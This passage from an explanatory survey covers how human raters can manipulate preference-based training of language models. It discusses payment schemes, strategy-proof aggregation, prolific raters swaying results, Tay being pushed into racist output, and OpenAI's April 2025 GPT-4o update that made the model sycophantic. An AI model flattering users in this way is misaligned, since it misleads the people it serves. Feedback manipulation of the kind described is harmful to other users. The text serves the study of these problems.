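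where the others' welfare includes the penalty for changing the model. In the household, if we ignore that penalty and treat A and B as groups of one, honest reports lead to Z. B gets 0.9 instead of the 1 that B would get alone, so A pays 0.1 and has 0.5 left from a programme worth 0.6. If A claims to be three people, the totals are 3 for X, 1 for Y and 2.7 for Z, so A gets X. But B now gets nothing, so A pays 1 and has nothing left.

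This works only if rewards and money have a common unit. Suppose a point of reward is worth ten units of money to A. A then ends up with 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 points by being honest and 10 − 1 = 9 points by lying, so A gains by lying. Sun and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the normalised rewards are the groups' true valuations in money. For human raters, that assumption brings back the problem of private scales, and it lets wealthier people buy influence more easily.

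The payments also take a lot of computation, because for each group the company has to train another model without that group to learn how the others would have fared. Using saved models from the main training run avoids this extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Shorter training runs preserve the guarantee, but the company may end up paying some of the groups. The payment rule also works only when the objective is a sum, so it can't be used with Nash's product or with a rule that favours the worst-off group.

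Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, an open language model, and two simulated groups. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group could raise its reward by exaggerating its size or by marking down whatever the other group liked. Once the groups had to pay, honest reporting was the best choice in every case. The tests covered only these two kinds of lie, and the company chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one each time.

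### What one dishonest rater can do

People who label data are usually paid, and a developer can hardly charge users for clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a method without payments. They assume that each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that a method estimates the weights from that rater's comparisons.

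They first show how a rater can manipulate a method that adds up the estimated rewards. In their example, rater 1 cares only about the first of two features and rater 2 only about the second. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

| Rater 1's reported weights | Total for a | Total for b | Chosen answer | True reward for rater 1 | True reward for rater 2 |
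|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (honest) | 1 | 0.75 | a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | b | 0.75 | 0 |

Rater 1 gains by choosing between answers as if the second feature were bad. Training to maximize the worst-off rater's reward instead of the sum of the raters' rewards doesn't prevent this, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a similar example. Scaling rater 1's weights down to the same overall size as rater 2's doesn't prevent it either, because b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

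In the worst case, one dishonest rater can eliminate nearly all of the result's value. Suppose nine honest raters each value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while a tenth values a at 0 and b at barely more than 0. Answer b rhymes, but none of the raters value rhyme. If the tenth rater labels as if a rhyme were worth slightly more than 9, the method chooses b, and the average reward falls from 0.9 to nearly zero.

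This example works only if the honest raters' preferences are much weaker than the strongest the method accepts. If every rater's weights were required to have the same overall size, the tenth rater couldn't outweigh the other nine. Equalising the raters' scales therefore prevents the worst damage here, although raters still have some reason to lie.

### The price of honesty, and a median that avoids it

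Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters and no further assumptions, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries.

The worst case is the household's problem on a larger scale. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1, share a second choice worth 0.99, and place almost no value on anything else. The shared choice has a total value of 9.9, while each favourite totals about 1. Strategy-proof methods can follow one rater, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick one of these rules at random, and none of these reliably finds the shared choice.

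To do better, the researchers add an assumption about the answers and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, together with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights.
3. It selects the policy that does best if the true weights are the least favourable ones within the margins of error.

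Suppose three raters' weights for humour are 1, 0.3 and −0.5, and their weights for detail are 0.2, 1 and 0.6. The medians are 0.3 and 0.6. If the first rater pretends to hate detail and reports −5, the median for detail stays at 0.6, but the mean falls from 0.6 to −1.13.

The added assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently, for instance by making answers funnier without making them less detailed. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. If the estimates are exact and the number of raters is odd, this is a majority vote on each feature, so nobody gains by lying. Multiplying a rater's weights by a positive number doesn't change the result. The household's choice doesn't satisfy the assumption, because showing more of X means showing less of Y or Z.

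With real data the estimates contain errors, and a small incentive to lie remains. It shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, provided that each rater's comparisons cover the full range of policies the agent might follow. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss in average reward is at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total is eight times as large.

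The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more raters take part, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. In the earlier example about college applications, 80% of users lose 0.1 if an answer mentions the Pell Grant and 20% gain 1. The average effect is a gain of 0.12, but the median is a loss of 0.1, so the algorithm would leave out the grant no matter how many raters took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the algorithm with proofs, but it has not been tested with real raters who are trying to sway the result.

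Other researchers judge raters by their past feedback. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust each rater's weight over time to find the most accurate one. They prove that the total loss over T rounds then grows in proportion to √T, instead of T as under plain averaging. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) covers the case where raters' preferences also change over time. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), a developer shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and uses their choices to estimate how reliable each user is. These methods make sense if raters are measuring the same thing, but a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would be judged unreliable.

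### Raters who give more labels

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter. Pranksters had it making racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters sent both extreme messages and an extreme number of them, and the defences against exaggeration address only the extreme messages. Security researchers have since reported that a single user can sometimes use ordinary feedback to affect how a model behaves towards others.

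Pooled training minimises the sum of the losses on all labels, so a rater who supplies nᵢ of the N labels gets nᵢ/N of the total weight. Suppose ten raters compare X with Y. One submits 910 labels for X, and the other nine submit 10 each for Y. X wins 91% of the pooled comparisons, although nine of the ten raters prefer Y.

The simplest remedy is to divide each rater's loss by that rater's number of labels:

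(1/k) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ lossᵢⱼ,

where j runs over the labels of rater i. X's share then falls to 10%. But each of the other raters' labels now counts 91 times as much as one of the prolific rater's, so a few slips by them matter a great deal. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the result is about as precise as one based on 111 equally weighted labels, although the developer has collected 1,000.

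A developer can also fit a separate model to each rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the usual pooled model assumes one preference mechanism for all annotators, and it links rater-specific models to hierarchical models. Like PEBS, hierarchical models pull the estimates for raters with few labels towards the average. If that average gives equal weight to each label instead of each rater, prolific raters again have more influence than others.

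| Method | Effect of extra labels from one rater | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling all labels | A larger share of the result | Prolific raters can outvote everybody else |
| Equal weight per rater | A more precise estimate of that rater's views | Random errors by people with few labels count heavily |
| A model for each rater | A more accurate model of that rater | Needs many labels per person and a rule for combining the models |
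| A fixed voting budget, as in Shelton's algorithm | A better idea of how to spend that rater's votes | Ignores how strongly a rater cares overall |

Even with equal shares, a prolific rater can have more effect than the others if the others give too little feedback to reveal what they want, as Cobot's User M showed. Caps such as Mehestan's limit this effect further. But all these remedies apply per account, so they give people a reason to open several.

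Giving each rater equal weight isn't always right. If raters are all judging whether a calculation is correct, 910 careful labels from one person contain much more information than 10 from another, and equal weighting would waste most of it. When raters have different tastes, the extra labels are closer to extra votes for that person.

Figures on current preference datasets are scarce, so it is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, from 227 annotators. That is about 184 labels per person on average, but a few people may have given most of them. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) examined eight older datasets for other language tasks. In four of them, a small group of annotators produced most of the examples.

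The choice of which annotators to exclude can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### The balance of rewards in GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a new source of feedback can upset the balance among a deployed model's reward signals, even without deliberate manipulation. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. It considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but concluded that they can favour agreeable answers.

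Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare models on a small number of real users. These A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the model by the same kind of feedback that had trained it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

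OpenAI concluded that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour, and that the company is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned more personalisation, which reduces the need to find one behaviour that suits everybody.

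OpenAI's longer account doesn't include the weights of the reward signals. The company also didn't explain whether someone who rates a hundred answers has more influence than someone who rates one. The episode is therefore clear evidence about the balance between reward signals, but not between users.

### What developers disclose

There is little public evidence from 2026 on how developers weight their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) surveys landmark papers on RLHF and related methods to show that they implicitly draw on three roles for annotators. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. The paper also describes what goes wrong when a developer confuses these roles.

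The annotators' role determines whether unequal numbers of labels are a problem. If annotators apply the designers' guidelines, it hardly matters who does most of the labelling, as long as that person applies them correctly. If they provide evidence, accurate annotators should count for more. If they represent the public, someone who gives a hundred times as many labels as another person gets a hundred times as many votes. The paper recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. A developer might then weight annotators by accuracy on factual errors and equally on matters of taste.
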